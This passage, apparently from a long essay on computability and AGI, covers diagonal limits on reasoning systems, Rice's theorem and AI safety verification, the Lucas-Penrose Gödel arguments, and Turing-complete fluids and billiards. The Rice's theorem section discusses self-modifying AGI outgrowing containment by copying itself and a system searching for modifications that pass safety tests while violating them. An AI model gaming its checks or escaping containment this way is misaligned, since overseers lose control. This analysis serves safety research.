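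The simple version needs A to respond every time, because G would otherwise wait for ever. Panigrahy and Sharan remove this condition by giving their program a written record of A's work instead of having it run A. The program takes a program P and a record T. If T is a genuine record of A judging P and ends in "always finishes", the program runs P on P and T, and returns the output with "Not" in front. Otherwise it stops at once. If A is accurate, this program always finishes, because it only runs programs that A has correctly approved. But if there were a genuine record of A approving this program, then the program, given its own text and that record, would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. So no such record exists, even if A sometimes runs for ever or makes random choices.

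They prove the same result for planning and for finding whether a path connects two points in a network. They also prove a similar limit for systems that give calibrated probabilities, where, for example, about 70 per cent of the programs rated 70 per cent likely to finish do finish.

Under this definition of human-level reasoning, one failure is enough to disqualify a system. Panigrahy and Sharan defend this with an analogy to chess. They argue that if most players could easily solve a position and a supposedly human-level system could not, the system would be missing some part of human thinking. But a chess position is the same problem for every player, while G is built from A. A different system, B, that assumes A's accuracy can follow the same proof and correctly output that G always finishes, although B will fail on a program built from B. The theorem therefore does not show that there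 is a problem people can solve and machines in general cannot.

The same construction applies to a trusted person. Suppose Alice never says anything false and Bob trusts her. A device shows Alice a full description of itself and prompts her to say whether it will stop. If she says "yes" within an hour, it runs forever; otherwise it stops. Alice cannot say "yes" within the hour, because that would make her answer false, so Bob can prove that the device will stop. Alice can follow his proof and may be certain that it is right, but she cannot give the answer within the hour. By the definition that disqualified A, Alice does not reason at human level. A device that waits for a person's reply is not strictly a program of the kind in the theorem, but if a program could reproduce Alice's answers, the theorem would apply to her directly.

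The result also does not rule out several kinds of AGI. A system could be accurate and reason at human level as long as nobody assumed it was accurate, because completing the proof about G requires that assumption. Or it could make occasional mistakes, as human experts do. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser versions of the three properties may be compatible and still useful. They also distinguish their theorem from the claims of philosopher John Lucas and physicist Roger Penrose, who used Gödel's theorem to argue that people can outdo every machine.

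### Can an algorithm create anything new?

Mappouras and Rossides (2025) draw a much more sweeping conclusion in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*. They define an AGI as a system that can innovate within a discipline and so open up functional capabilities previously unknown in that discipline. They claim to have formally proved that no algorithm can show a functional capability that was not already present in it at the start. In their view, an AI model can use, combine and rearrange its existing capabilities, but it can never be truly creative in science, engineering, art or sport.

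The claim depends on what it means for a capability to be already present. A fixed program's rules and input determine everything it will do, up to chance if it uses random numbers. If everything that follows from the rules and input counts as present, nothing a program does can be new, and the conclusion follows almost from the definition. But this definition also covers results that would surprise the programmer. Hertel's pattern-spotting program settled more than a million cases of the busy beaver problem, and by this standard all of its proofs were present before he ran it.

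The concession about combinations also covers more than it seems to, because combinations of a Turing machine's elementary steps can compute any computable function. Addition, for example, is not one of those steps, but a small machine can add by combining them. If a combination can be a new capability, machines can have new capabilities. A critic who denies this has to explain why human inventions are different, since a new proof combines known rules of inference and a new engine combines known materials and physical effects.

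Probably no finite physical system could meet the stricter standard. A person starts life with a certain body and brain, and then receives light, sound, food and other people's words. If physical laws determine what she does next, or determine it up to chance, then her later discoveries were present in her starting state and surroundings in the same sense that a program's outputs are present in its code and input. It is reasonable to count what she learns from the world as new to her, but then what a program learns from data should count as new to the program. The remaining way to separate people from machines is to claim that human creativity is noncomputable, which is an additional premise about people that a theorem about algorithms cannot establish. Mappouras and Rossides say that their proof has implications for the origins of human intelligence.

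Machines can be creative under another definition of novelty. Ammon (2010), in *Informal Concepts in Machines*, proves that there is a procedure which, given any list of computable functions that a program can produce, generates a computable function that is not on the list. The standard method is another diagonal argument. Suppose the list begins with f₀(n) = n, f₁(n) = 2n and f₂(n) = n². Define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1, so that g(0) = 1, g(1) = 3 and g(2) = 5. Since g differs from each fₙ at n, it is not on the list. Ammon calls machines that can go beyond a given list in this way creative, and argues that any intelligent machine should be able to do it.

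Mappouras and Rossides could answer, correctly, that the procedure for building g was in the machine from the start. But people who use the diagonal argument also follow a procedure, usually one they learned from a textbook. Finding g is a very modest kind of creativity, since the procedure is mechanical and the result is rarely of interest. Neither definition distinguishes important discoveries from unimportant ones, though that distinction is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether a machine can innovate.

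### Rice's theorem and proofs of safety

In 1953 Henry Rice proved a theorem about properties that depend only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the program has it.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose the property is never outputting the word "launch", and some checker is always right about it. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P without showing its output and then outputs "launch". Q outputs "launch" if and only if P stops, so the checker's verdict on Q would reveal whether P stops, and no algorithm can do that for every P. A similar construction works for any property that the theorem covers.

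Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to AI safety. He treats safety as a property of what a system does, and concludes that no algorithm can certify the safety of every system powerful enough to run any program. He notes that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has at most 100 states, which a checker can determine by counting them. Panigrahy and Sharan mention a related result by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) on the impossibility of containing a superintelligence, and refer readers to a 2023 survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy for more limits of this kind.

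Rice's theorem limits the guarantees that anyone could give about an AGI, but has no bearing on whether an AGI can exist. A system may be safe even if no general method can certify it, just as a program may run for ever without anyone being able to prove that it will. People work with colleagues without a proof of what they will do. The theorem would count against AGI only if general intelligence required a certificate of safety, and humans are intelligent without one.

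Rice's theorem does not prevent proofs about particular systems either. The busy beaver collaboration, for example, determined whether each five-state machine halts. Engineers can also choose a design whose safety is easy to prove. They can guarantee that a system never outputs "launch" by passing all its output through a filter that deletes the word. The filter works whatever the program behind it does. Defining safety is usually harder, since no list of forbidden words comes close to "do no harm", but Rice's theorem does not cause that difficulty.

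According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues (2025) propose to avoid undecidability by restricting AGI to finite systems that are guaranteed to halt, so that one could in principle check every possible case. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the question is decidable for one fixed finite system, though he shows that the check can be intractable. But he objects that an AGI could modify itself, so a guarantee would have to cover every finite system it might become. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. A finite table can record the tape and the head's position at each step of a program's finished run. A statement that describes such a table is true in some finite structure only if the program halts, so determining whether the statement is false in all finite structures would require solving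 the halting problem.

This objection holds only if there is no limit on the size of the systems the AGI might become. If the AGI has to stay on hardware with a fixed amount of memory, its code is stored in that memory, and rewriting the code just changes the system's state. The original system and all its successors then form a single finite system, and checking every reachable state would cover them all. The check would take far too long on any realistic computer, so the difficulty is again intractability. Undecidability returns if the system can keep acquiring memory without limit. No physical system can do this forever, but any fixed limit would be hard to enforce on a system that could copy itself onto other computers.

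Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AGI cannot solve the problem by supervising another, because any supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and need its own supervisor. This argument overlooks the case where the supervised system supplies a proof. Coq could check the five-state busy beaver proof, although it could not have discovered that proof in any reasonable time. A supervisor could likewise be a simple program that rejects every modification without a valid proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita counts this method, called proof-carrying code, among the containment strategies that each give up the system's freedom to change in any way, a limit on verification time, or an exact guarantee. Such a supervisor would block some safe improvements that nobody had managed to prove safe. How much ability the system would lose depends on how many useful changes lack a proof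 that someone can find, and Rice's theorem gives no estimate of that number.

Developers without proofs have to rely on tests, and a finite number of tests can't cover every case. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any limited method of checking that never rejects correct evidence, some sequence of self-modifications passes at every stage while the system keeps violating the safety property. Like Xu and colleagues' theorem, this result shows that a bad case exists but not how likely it is. It gives safety engineers more reason to worry than a contrived question gives users, because a capable system whose goal was to pass the tests might search for such a sequence.

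## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine can be a complete model of a human mind, because for any machine proposed as a model there is a truth of arithmetic that the machine cannot prove but a person can see to be true. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and published a new version in 1994. A theorem about what machines cannot do does not usually show that people can do it, but Lucas and Penrose think Gödel's incompleteness theorems are an exception, because the proof that a machine cannot prove a certain statement also seems to convince the reader that the statement is true.

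### The incompleteness theorems

A formal system has an exact language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving theorems from them, all definite enough that a program can check whether a supposed proof is correct. For any formal system, a Turing machine can therefore list exactly its theorems by going through all strings of symbols and outputting the theorem whenever a string is a correct proof. This is why a result about formal systems can apply to machines.

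The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms state simple facts about whole numbers, such as x + 0 = x, and include the principle of induction. According to this principle, if 0 has a property, and the next number after any number with the property also has it, then every number has it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is complete if it proves one or the other for every sentence in its language. Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms, as Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, points out. Arithmetic is different. In 1931 Gödel published two theorems, which in their modern form hold for every consistent formal system F that contains enough arithmetic:

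- First incompleteness theorem: there is a sentence of arithmetic that F can neither prove nor disprove.
- Second incompleteness theorem: F cannot prove that F is consistent.

The condition that a program can check F's proofs is essential. If we took every truth of arithmetic as an axiom, the resulting system would be consistent and complete, but no program could check whether a given statement was an axiom.

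Gödel proved the first theorem by constructing a sentence G that, in effect, states that F does not prove G.

1. Give each symbol a number, and combine these so that every formula and every proof has its own number. If the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the equals sign has the number 2, the formula 0 = 0 could have the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90.
2. Checking a proof is now a calculation with numbers, so a formula of arithmetic can express "m is the number of a proof in F of sentence number n".
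3. Some formulas have a blank, such as "x is even". Filling a formula's blank with the formula's own number is also a calculation, so arithmetic can express that too.
4. Let A be the formula "F has no proof of the sentence you get by filling the blank in formula number x with x".
5. A has a number, a. Fill the blank in A with a, and call the resulting sentence G. It states that F has no proof of the sentence you get by filling the blank in formula number a with a. That sentence is G itself.
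6. Suppose that F proves G. The proof has a number, and F can confirm by calculation that it is a proof of G. F can therefore also prove that G is false, so F is inconsistent.
7. If F is consistent, then, it does not prove G. This is what G states, so G is true.

To show that F cannot disprove G either, Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency. The logician J. Barkley Rosser later constructed a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

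The second theorem follows because F can carry out the argument in steps 1 to 7 itself. F can therefore prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which step 7 rules out.

A stronger system can often prove what a weaker one cannot. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, which also has axioms about sets of numbers, can prove that PA is consistent. Second-order arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency either, but third-order arithmetic can prove it, and so on.

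### Turing's reply and Gödel's disjunction

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing answered what he called "the mathematical objection", that theorems like Gödel's reveal a limit on machines that people do not share. He replied that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that someone who finds a question one machine gets wrong has outdone only that machine, since another might have answered correctly. In a 1951 paper, which Rapaport quotes, Turing conceded that every machine would fail on some questions that a mathematician could answer. But he thought that mathematicians who can find entirely new methods must also make mistakes.

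Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems than Lucas later did. In a 1951 lecture, he considered everything that an idealized human mind could prove with unlimited time and memory. This idealization is so strong that, in Koellner's formal version, the mind knows every truth of pure logic, even though most of these truths contain more symbols than the observable universe has particles.

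1. Assume that the idealized mind proves only truths.
2. Suppose that some machine outputs exactly the sentences that this mind can prove.
3. All the machine's outputs are then true, so by the first theorem there is a truth of arithmetic that it does not output.
4. The mind therefore cannot prove this truth. It cannot disprove it either, because it proves only truths.

So either no machine matches the idealized mind, or there are mathematical questions that no human could ever settle, or both. This is known as Gödel's disjunction, and Gödel called it a "mathematically established fact". He believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that human reason can settle every mathematical question, but he did not think he could prove either claim.

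Not everyone accepts even the disjunction. Avron (2020) names several critics, including the philosophers Stewart Shapiro and Timothy Williamson, and finds that different authors state the two alternatives in ways that are not equivalent. Because the argument is about an idealized mind that nobody has, the logician Solomon Feferman asked what "idealized" means.

### The arguments of Lucas and Penrose

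Lucas claimed to establish the alternative that Gödel believed but could not prove. His argument has four steps.

1. A machine that models a mind follows the rules of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, F cannot prove its Gödel sentence G.
3. A person can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of her mind.

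If a supporter of AI replies that a second machine can prove G, Lucas can construct a Gödel sentence for that machine. His argument therefore does not require a single sentence that no machine can prove.

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose applied the idea to mathematicians as a community.

1. Suppose that mathematicians decide what is true by following an algorithm.
2. They can convince one another by explaining their proofs, so they all follow what is in effect the same algorithm.
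3. If they knew what the algorithm was, they would see that it leads only to truths, because it consists of steps that they themselves find convincing.
4. They would then see that its Gödel sentence is true, although the algorithm cannot establish this.
5. It is therefore not the algorithm that they follow.

Penrose went on to suggest that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

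### Knowing that a system is consistent

Both arguments depend on their third step. The philosopher Hilary Putnam identified the problem with this step in 1960, when he criticized an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. A person who follows Gödel's proof learns only that G is true if F is consistent, which F can also prove. To do better than F, the person has to know that F is consistent.

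Knowing whether a system is consistent is sometimes as hard as solving the most famous problems in mathematics. Koellner gives the example of Peano arithmetic (PA) with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, and it is still unsettled. It is equivalent to the claim that a certain calculation will never find a counterexample. If there is a counterexample, PA can confirm it, so adding the hypothesis makes the system inconsistent. If there is none, the extra axiom is true and the system is consistent. So to know whether the system is consistent, one has to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

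For any program, the same construction adds to PA the axiom that the program never stops. If the program does stop, PA can prove this by following the program's steps, so the new system is inconsistent. If the program never stops, the new system is consistent. Anyone who could always tell whether a system is consistent could therefore solve the halting problem. Koellner concludes that Lucas and Penrose cannot start by assuming that people have this ability, because the assumption already contains their conclusion.

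Lucas replied that anyone who proposes a machine as a model of the mind must think it is consistent, since an inconsistent machine would make a poor model. This has some force against a supporter of AI who proposes a particular machine. But one can believe some machine matches the human mind without knowing which one, just as one can believe a murder has a culprit before there is a suspect. And even someone with good reason to think a machine is consistent may have no proof that it is.

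Constructing a system's Gödel sentence also takes no special insight. The construction is mechanical, so a program can add G to F as a new axiom, find the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, add that too, and continue. It can combine infinitely many such additions into one system and start again from there. Turing studied how far such extensions can go in work published in 1939. At some point one has to judge which descriptions of ever longer series of extensions are legitimate. No algorithm can do this in every case, and Lucas would need to show that people can.

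### Whether people are consistent

The incompleteness theorems apply only to consistent systems, and people make mistakes, sometimes in their most basic principles. In 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege published axioms that he regarded as laws of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction.

Penrose replies in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that he is concerned only with what they would accept as beyond doubt after careful reflection. This distinction is reasonable, since Frege recognized the contradiction as soon as he saw it. But it makes the third step harder to defend. Frege had reflected carefully on his axioms for years, so the feeling that a principle is beyond doubt does not guarantee its truth.

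Machines do not have to be consistent either, at least in what they assert. A processor may follow its rules perfectly while a chatbot running on it claims that a conjecture is true in one conversation and false in another. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so an inconsistent formal system proves everything. But a chatbot that contradicts itself does not then assert every sentence, and neither does a person. Lucas first treats the machine's assertions as the theorems of a formal system, which does not fit a machine that guesses, changes its mind and sometimes makes mistakes. Such a machine can assert G without violating Gödel's theorem, which only prevents a consistent system from proving it.

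A machine that makes mistakes might therefore match a person who also makes them. To rule this out, Lucas and Penrose have to consider an idealized person who makes none, so their argument no longer concerns the abilities of actual people.

### Knowing which machine one is

Even if idealized people are consistent, they might be machines without knowing which machines they are. Gödel raised this possibility in 1951, and the philosopher Paul Benacerraf used it against Lucas in 1967. Gödel said that if the mind were equivalent to some machine, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything this machine produced was correct. If they knew that, they would also know that the machine was consistent, which the machine could not prove.

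Koellner makes this reply precise with a formal system called EAT, which has axioms about arithmetic, truth and what the idealized mind can prove. The axioms give Lucas and Penrose the best chance by assuming that this mind has great powers. For example, it proves only truths, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson determined whether three further claims are compatible with the axioms.

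| Claim | Compatible with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some machine has exactly the same mathematical output as the idealized mind. | Yes |
| The idealized mind knows that some machine has the same output. | Yes |
| There is a particular machine that the idealized mind knows to have the same output. | No |

The difference between the last two claims is easy to miss. Someone who has forgotten her locker number knows that one of the lockers is hers, but not which one. Koellner thinks supporters of Lucas's argument may have seen correctly that the idealized mind cannot know which machine it is, and wrongly concluded that it is not a machine.

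The first claim is compatible with EAT, so nobody can refute it from EAT's axioms. Lucas and Penrose would need an additional assumption, but Koellner finds no assumption in their early arguments beyond those in EAT.

Penrose thinks it implausible that mathematicians follow an algorithm that they could never know. He also argues that if engineers built a robot mathematician, its algorithm would not be hidden from them, because they would know the procedures that produced it. But the engineers would also need to know that the algorithm leads only to truths. The developers of a language model have its complete program and every number that it learned in training, yet they cannot prove that its mathematical assertions are all true, and they can usually find some that are false. A complete scan of a mathematician's brain might leave neuroscientists in the same position.

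### Penrose's 1994 argument

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose tries to make the argument without knowing in advance that the formal system F is sound, meaning that F proves only truths. He begins by supposing "I am F", where F captures everything he can establish beyond doubt.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. I know that I am sound. On this supposition, F is therefore sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On the supposition, the extra axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
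4. On the supposition, the Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. I have now established that if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. If F captures everything I can establish, F can prove this conditional statement.
6. F′ includes F and also has the axiom "I am F". It can therefore prove its own Gödel sentence, which contradicts step 4.
7. I am therefore not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

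This version is better because Penrose no longer has to check whether F is consistent. Its soundness follows from his own soundness and the supposition that he is F. But F must be able to express "I am F", and it is not obvious how to turn a statement about a particular person into a sentence of a formal system. Savelyev (2018) mentions this gap in *Non-computability of human intelligence*, even though he defends a similar argument.

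In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, his review of the book, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) found a deeper problem in step 2. He grants that people may be sound but denies that they can know it in the way Penrose needs. The premise that they can know it leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about machines. The contradiction arises from the sentence S, "I can never establish S".

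1. Suppose that I can establish S. Since I am sound, S is true, so I can never establish it. This is a contradiction.
2. I therefore cannot establish S.
3. That is what S states, so S is true. By this reasoning I have just established S, which contradicts step 2.

Penrose derives a contradiction from two assumptions, that he is F and that he knows he is sound, and rejects the first. But the second leads to a contradiction by itself when it covers sentences about what he can establish, as his argument requires. Someone with an immaterial soul or a noncomputable brain would therefore face the same problem. Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in 1998 that Penrose's reasoning depends on ambiguities in his key terms and leads to paradox.

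A defender could try to save the argument with a more careful theory of truth. Logicians have several ways to prevent sentences like S from causing contradictions, and Gödel hoped that a solution to such paradoxes would allow a proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests this with the system DTK, in which sentences about truth and provability can themselves be true or provable, within limits that avoid paradox. Gödel's disjunction is again a theorem, but Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK, and neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted there. Koellner finds that stronger assumptions about what the idealized mind can prove don't change this, and he sees reasons to doubt that another plausible theory of truth would.

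Stern proves in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that no consistent theory can formalize Penrose's argument in a straightforward way. He constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but considers the resulting argument implausible. Corradini and Galvan (2022) are more sympathetic. In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, they argue that two steps Koellner rejects become legitimate if one interprets the formulas as about arithmetic only, but they still find the argument partly inconclusive.

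Penrose has continued to defend his argument, including in a 2006 lecture and a 2011 paper based on it. The formal results do not rule out his view that no machine matches the idealized mind, but Gödel's theorems do not establish it.

### Savelyev's defence and his later theorem

In 2018 the mathematician Yasha Savelyev tried to reach a conclusion like Penrose's without using Gödel's theorem, and with a weaker assumption about human soundness. He imagines a person in a sealed room with a very fast computer. An experimenter claims to have a program that correctly predicts the behaviour of the person and computer together. She puts its code on the computer and asks the person for a whole number.

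The person wants to prove her wrong. He could run the program and add one to its prediction, but the program would have to simulate him running the program, and it might never finish. He therefore studies the code and reasons that the prediction can't depend on his computer finishing a calculation of that same prediction, because he would then add one and make it false. He concludes that it must come from the part of the program that models what he would answer if his computer returned no result. He runs only that part. If it finishes within a second, he adds one to its result. If it takes longer, he answers at once. His computer is so fast that one second of its calculation could represent more than 300 years of his thinking, so by answering within a few minutes he shows that the program was wrong about his timing.

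Lucas and Penrose assume that the person's reasoning about arithmetic is sound in general. Savelyev assumes only that the person is right about which calculation gives the program's prediction. Savelyev considers this assumption extremely weak and concludes that some human thought is noncomputable.

But a robot could follow the same instructions. It could read its own code, work out which calculation should predict its answer, and add one to the result. We know that a program controls the robot, so a copy of that program would predict its answer correctly. The robot must therefore be wrong about which calculation gives the prediction. A person who reasons in the same way could be wrong for the same reason. Savelyev's theorem allows this, since it states only that a person who behaves as described cannot be both computable and sound in the required sense. Savelyev rejects the possibility that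 people are unsound, on the grounds that they trust their mathematical reasoning and have overwhelming evidence that it works. But that evidence comes from ordinary mathematics, not from attempts to contradict predictions of one's own behaviour.

Savelyev (2022) is more cautious in a later paper, *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, and says that Penrose's argument must contain an error somewhere. The argument goes from a machine to a Gödel sentence by computable steps, so it is hard to see how it could demonstrate a noncomputable ability.

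The 2022 paper instead repairs Gödel's disjunction to allow for mistakes. Suppose we let a machine revise its assertions, as in limit computability, and count only the sentences that it eventually asserts and never withdraws. For example, a machine could assert of every equation of a certain kind that it has no whole-number solution, search for solutions, and withdraw the assertion whenever it finds one. The assertions it never withdraws are exactly the true ones. No program can list exactly these assertions, because no program can confirm, for every one of them, that it will never be withdrawn.

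This creates a problem for Gödel's original argument. Even if every brain is computable, the sentences that humanity would settle on in an unlimited future might not be the theorems of any ordinary formal system, because the idealization alone could make them noncomputable. Savelyev therefore extends both incompleteness theorems to machines that correct themselves, under a condition somewhat stronger than consistency. If the physical processes behind human mathematics are computable, and humanity's eventual conclusions include PA and meet this condition, then there is a truth of arithmetic that humanity will never prove.

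Savelyev finds it implausible that humanity's eventual conclusions would be unsound, because mathematical knowledge seems to converge on the truth. On this view, either brains do something noncomputable or human reason has an absolute limit. The second possibility is not an argument against AGI, since machines could have the same limit.

### What AI systems have done in mathematics

Lucas and Penrose wrote when computers could calculate well but did little original mathematics. AI systems have since improved quickly. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A year later a version of the company's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six new problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

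AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a proof checker like Coq. Lean checks the derivation, so readers only have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem. Gemini wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so the contest's graders had to check the reasoning themselves.

Olympiad problems demand less than research does. The people who set them already know a solution, and contestants have only a few hours to find one. A research mathematician often doesn't know whether a conjecture is true, or whether anyone could prove it with existing methods.

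Even so, the contest problems were new, and the systems had to find the proofs themselves. This is evidence against the claim that finding a proof requires an ability that no computer has. But people may find proofs differently. The philosopher Aaron Sloman, for example, argues that digital computers cannot reproduce the spatial reasoning behind ancient geometry. He asks how the number of corners, edges and faces changes when you slice one corner off a solid with flat sides. For a cube, most people can picture the cut and see that a small triangle replaces the corner, so the cube's 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces become 10, 15 and 7. Rapaport replies that AI only has to reach such results by some computable method, which need not be the one people use.

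No list of AI results could refute Lucas and Penrose's claim, because even a machine that had proved every theorem in every mathematics library might fail to prove something that an idealized mind could see. Each of AlphaProof's proofs follows the rules of a formal system, and everybody in the debate agrees that machines can find such proofs. If the system is consistent, none of these proofs proves the system's own Gödel sentence. An AI could adopt a stronger system that does prove it, but Lucas would then point to the stronger system's Gödel sentence.

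Human achievements cannot confirm the claim either, because mathematicians have proved only finitely many theorems. To show that people surpass every machine, we would need to know what they could prove with unlimited time and no mistakes, and no mathematician has worked under those conditions. A machine could match actual mathematicians without meeting that standard, and Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem would not rule out such a machine if it sometimes made mistakes.

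## Dynamical systems whose long-run behaviour is undecidable

The halting problem is about programs and Gödel's theorems are about formal systems, but an agent also has to predict physical motion, such as where a ball will bounce or where a river will carry a stick. In idealized models, questions about such motion can be undecidable too. In 1990 Cristopher Moore described a particle whose path carries out the steps of a Turing machine.

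### A tape inside a point

Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, stores a machine's whole tape in the position of a single point. The tape is a row of 0s and 1s, with a dot marking the head's position. The digits to the right of the dot, read as a binary fraction, give the point's horizontal coordinate. The digits to the left, read outwards from the dot, give its vertical coordinate. For example, the tape …0011.1000… has the horizontal coordinate 0.1000… and the vertical coordinate 0.1100… in binary, which is the point (1/2, 3/4). Every tape becomes a point in a square with sides of length 1. Moore labels the points slightly differently, but ordinary binary is enough to show the method.

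When the head moves one cell to the right, so does the dot. One digit leaves the front of the right-hand fraction and joins the front of the left-hand one. The horizontal coordinate therefore doubles and loses its whole-number part. The vertical coordinate halves, and increases by 1/2 if the digit was a 1. This stretches shapes in the square horizontally and squeezes them vertically.

The machine also has to rewrite its tape. Moore's worked example reads only three cells, the one just before the dot and the two just after it, so eight rules cover every case. One rule changes 0.10 to 1.11 and then moves the dot one place to the right. For example, the tape …0000.1000…, which is the point (1/2, 0), becomes …0001.1100… after rewriting and …0011.1000… after the dot moves, which is the point (1/2, 3/4). All the tapes that match a given rule form one rectangle in the square, and the rule moves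 that rectangle as a block, so the eight rectangles and their destinations describe the whole system.

A longer list of rectangles can reproduce any Turing machine if some of the cells next to the dot record the machine's internal state. A question about the point's path then becomes the halting problem.

1. Take a Turing machine and an input. Together they give a starting point whose coordinates are exactly known fractions.
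2. The machine is in a halting state whenever certain symbols stand next to the dot, which means that the point is in a certain region A.
3. The machine therefore stops if and only if the point ever enters A.
4. An algorithm that could tell, for every starting point, whether the point will ever enter A would solve the halting problem. No such algorithm exists.

If the machine is universal, this holds for one fixed list of rectangles. Moore shows that it is also undecidable whether a given point will ever return to where it started, and whether such a map is chaotic.

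Moore also explains how to build the map from a moving particle and curved mirrors. The particle passes upwards through a flat window at the point that represents the tape. Mirrors then stretch and squeeze the pattern of possible paths and send the particle back to the window, so each pass carries out one step. The design needs only finitely many mirrors, one set for each rectangle, and a smooth force field could replace them. Moore calls his systems "somewhat contrived", but he finds it plausible that the motion of three bodies under gravity could be equally complex.

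### How this differs from chaos

In a chaotic system, a forecast fails because nobody knows the starting state exactly. The doubling rule is chaotic, but someone who knows that the sequence started at exactly 0.3 can predict it forever, because the same four values keep repeating. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so the first digit after a thousand steps is the thousand-and-first digit of the starting number.

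Moore's maps don't allow this, because the rewriting rules may change a digit many times before it reaches the dot. Knowing the exact starting point therefore doesn't help determine whether the point ever enters region A. If it hasn't entered A after a billion steps, it still might. The difficulty also doesn't depend on small differences growing rapidly. In Moore's eight-rule example, nearby points separate more slowly than exponentially, because the dot moves back and forth, often reversing earlier stretching.

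### Billiard tables and fluids

Moore's particle moves in three dimensions, and Moore suspected that simpler motion could not support universal computation. Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, proved that two dimensions are enough. For any Turing machine, they design a flat table with fixed walls on which a single ball carries out the machine's computation. No general algorithm can determine whether such a ball will ever reach a given place or repeat its path. The construction requires a point-sized ball that loses no speed when it bounces, and walls with infinitely many wiggles, which no wall made of a finite number of atoms could have.

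Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, construct a fluid flow that simulates a universal Turing machine. The flow is steady, meaning that the velocity at each place never changes, although a speck carried by the fluid keeps moving. Some of the fluid circulates inside a solid ring. Each time a speck goes round the ring, it crosses the same disc at a new point, and a map like Moore's determines which point. Each lap corresponds to one step of the machine, and the speck enters a certain region if and only if the machine stops. Two specks in a steady flow can never merge, so two different tapes must never lead to the same tape. Cardona and colleagues therefore use a reversible machine, whose every step can be undone. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible machines can do every computation, so this choice doesn't limit what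 the flow can compute.

This construction needs several idealizations. The fluid obeys the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that slows real fluids. It fills a three-dimensional sphere, a finite space without edges. The speck has to start at exactly the right point. Cardona and colleagues also tailor the geometry to the flow, choosing the flow first and then adjusting how distances are measured inside the ring until the flow satisfies the equations.

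They also calculated the effect of viscosity on this flow. The flow would slow exponentially, so a speck would travel only a limited distance even in unlimited time. If the flow lost half its speed every minute, a speck that began at ten laps a minute would complete about 14 laps, so the flow could carry out only about 14 steps of the computation.

Later constructions avoid some of these idealizations and introduce others:

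- *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) deals with flows that change over time. The whole flow carries out the computation, instead of the path of one speck, but the space it fills may have as many as about 10³⁵ dimensions.
- *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes a steady flow in ordinary three-dimensional space, with ordinary distances. It still has no viscosity, and the construction tolerates disturbances only if they fade fast enough far away.
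- Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, found steady flows that compute at any viscosity. They belong to a special type for which the friction term in the equations is exactly zero. They exist only in certain closed spaces, and again somebody has to change how distances are measured, usually by a large amount.

The most recent claim comes from AI-generated mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of the release, describes nine closely related manuscripts about a viscous fluid that starts at rest. A chosen force stirs the fluid so that a marked particle enters a certain region if and only if a given machine stops. One can choose the flow first and then define the force as whatever the equations require to produce it. The review lists the supporting lemmas,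 but not the main paper, as formalized, so the claim remains unverified.

None of these fluids is a computer in the everyday sense. In Cardona and colleagues' flow, one must choose an output to test for before releasing the speck, and the speck's path then shows only whether the machine stops with that output. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) cautions that being "Turing-complete" in this sense differs in important ways from emulating a universal machine.

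### What noise does

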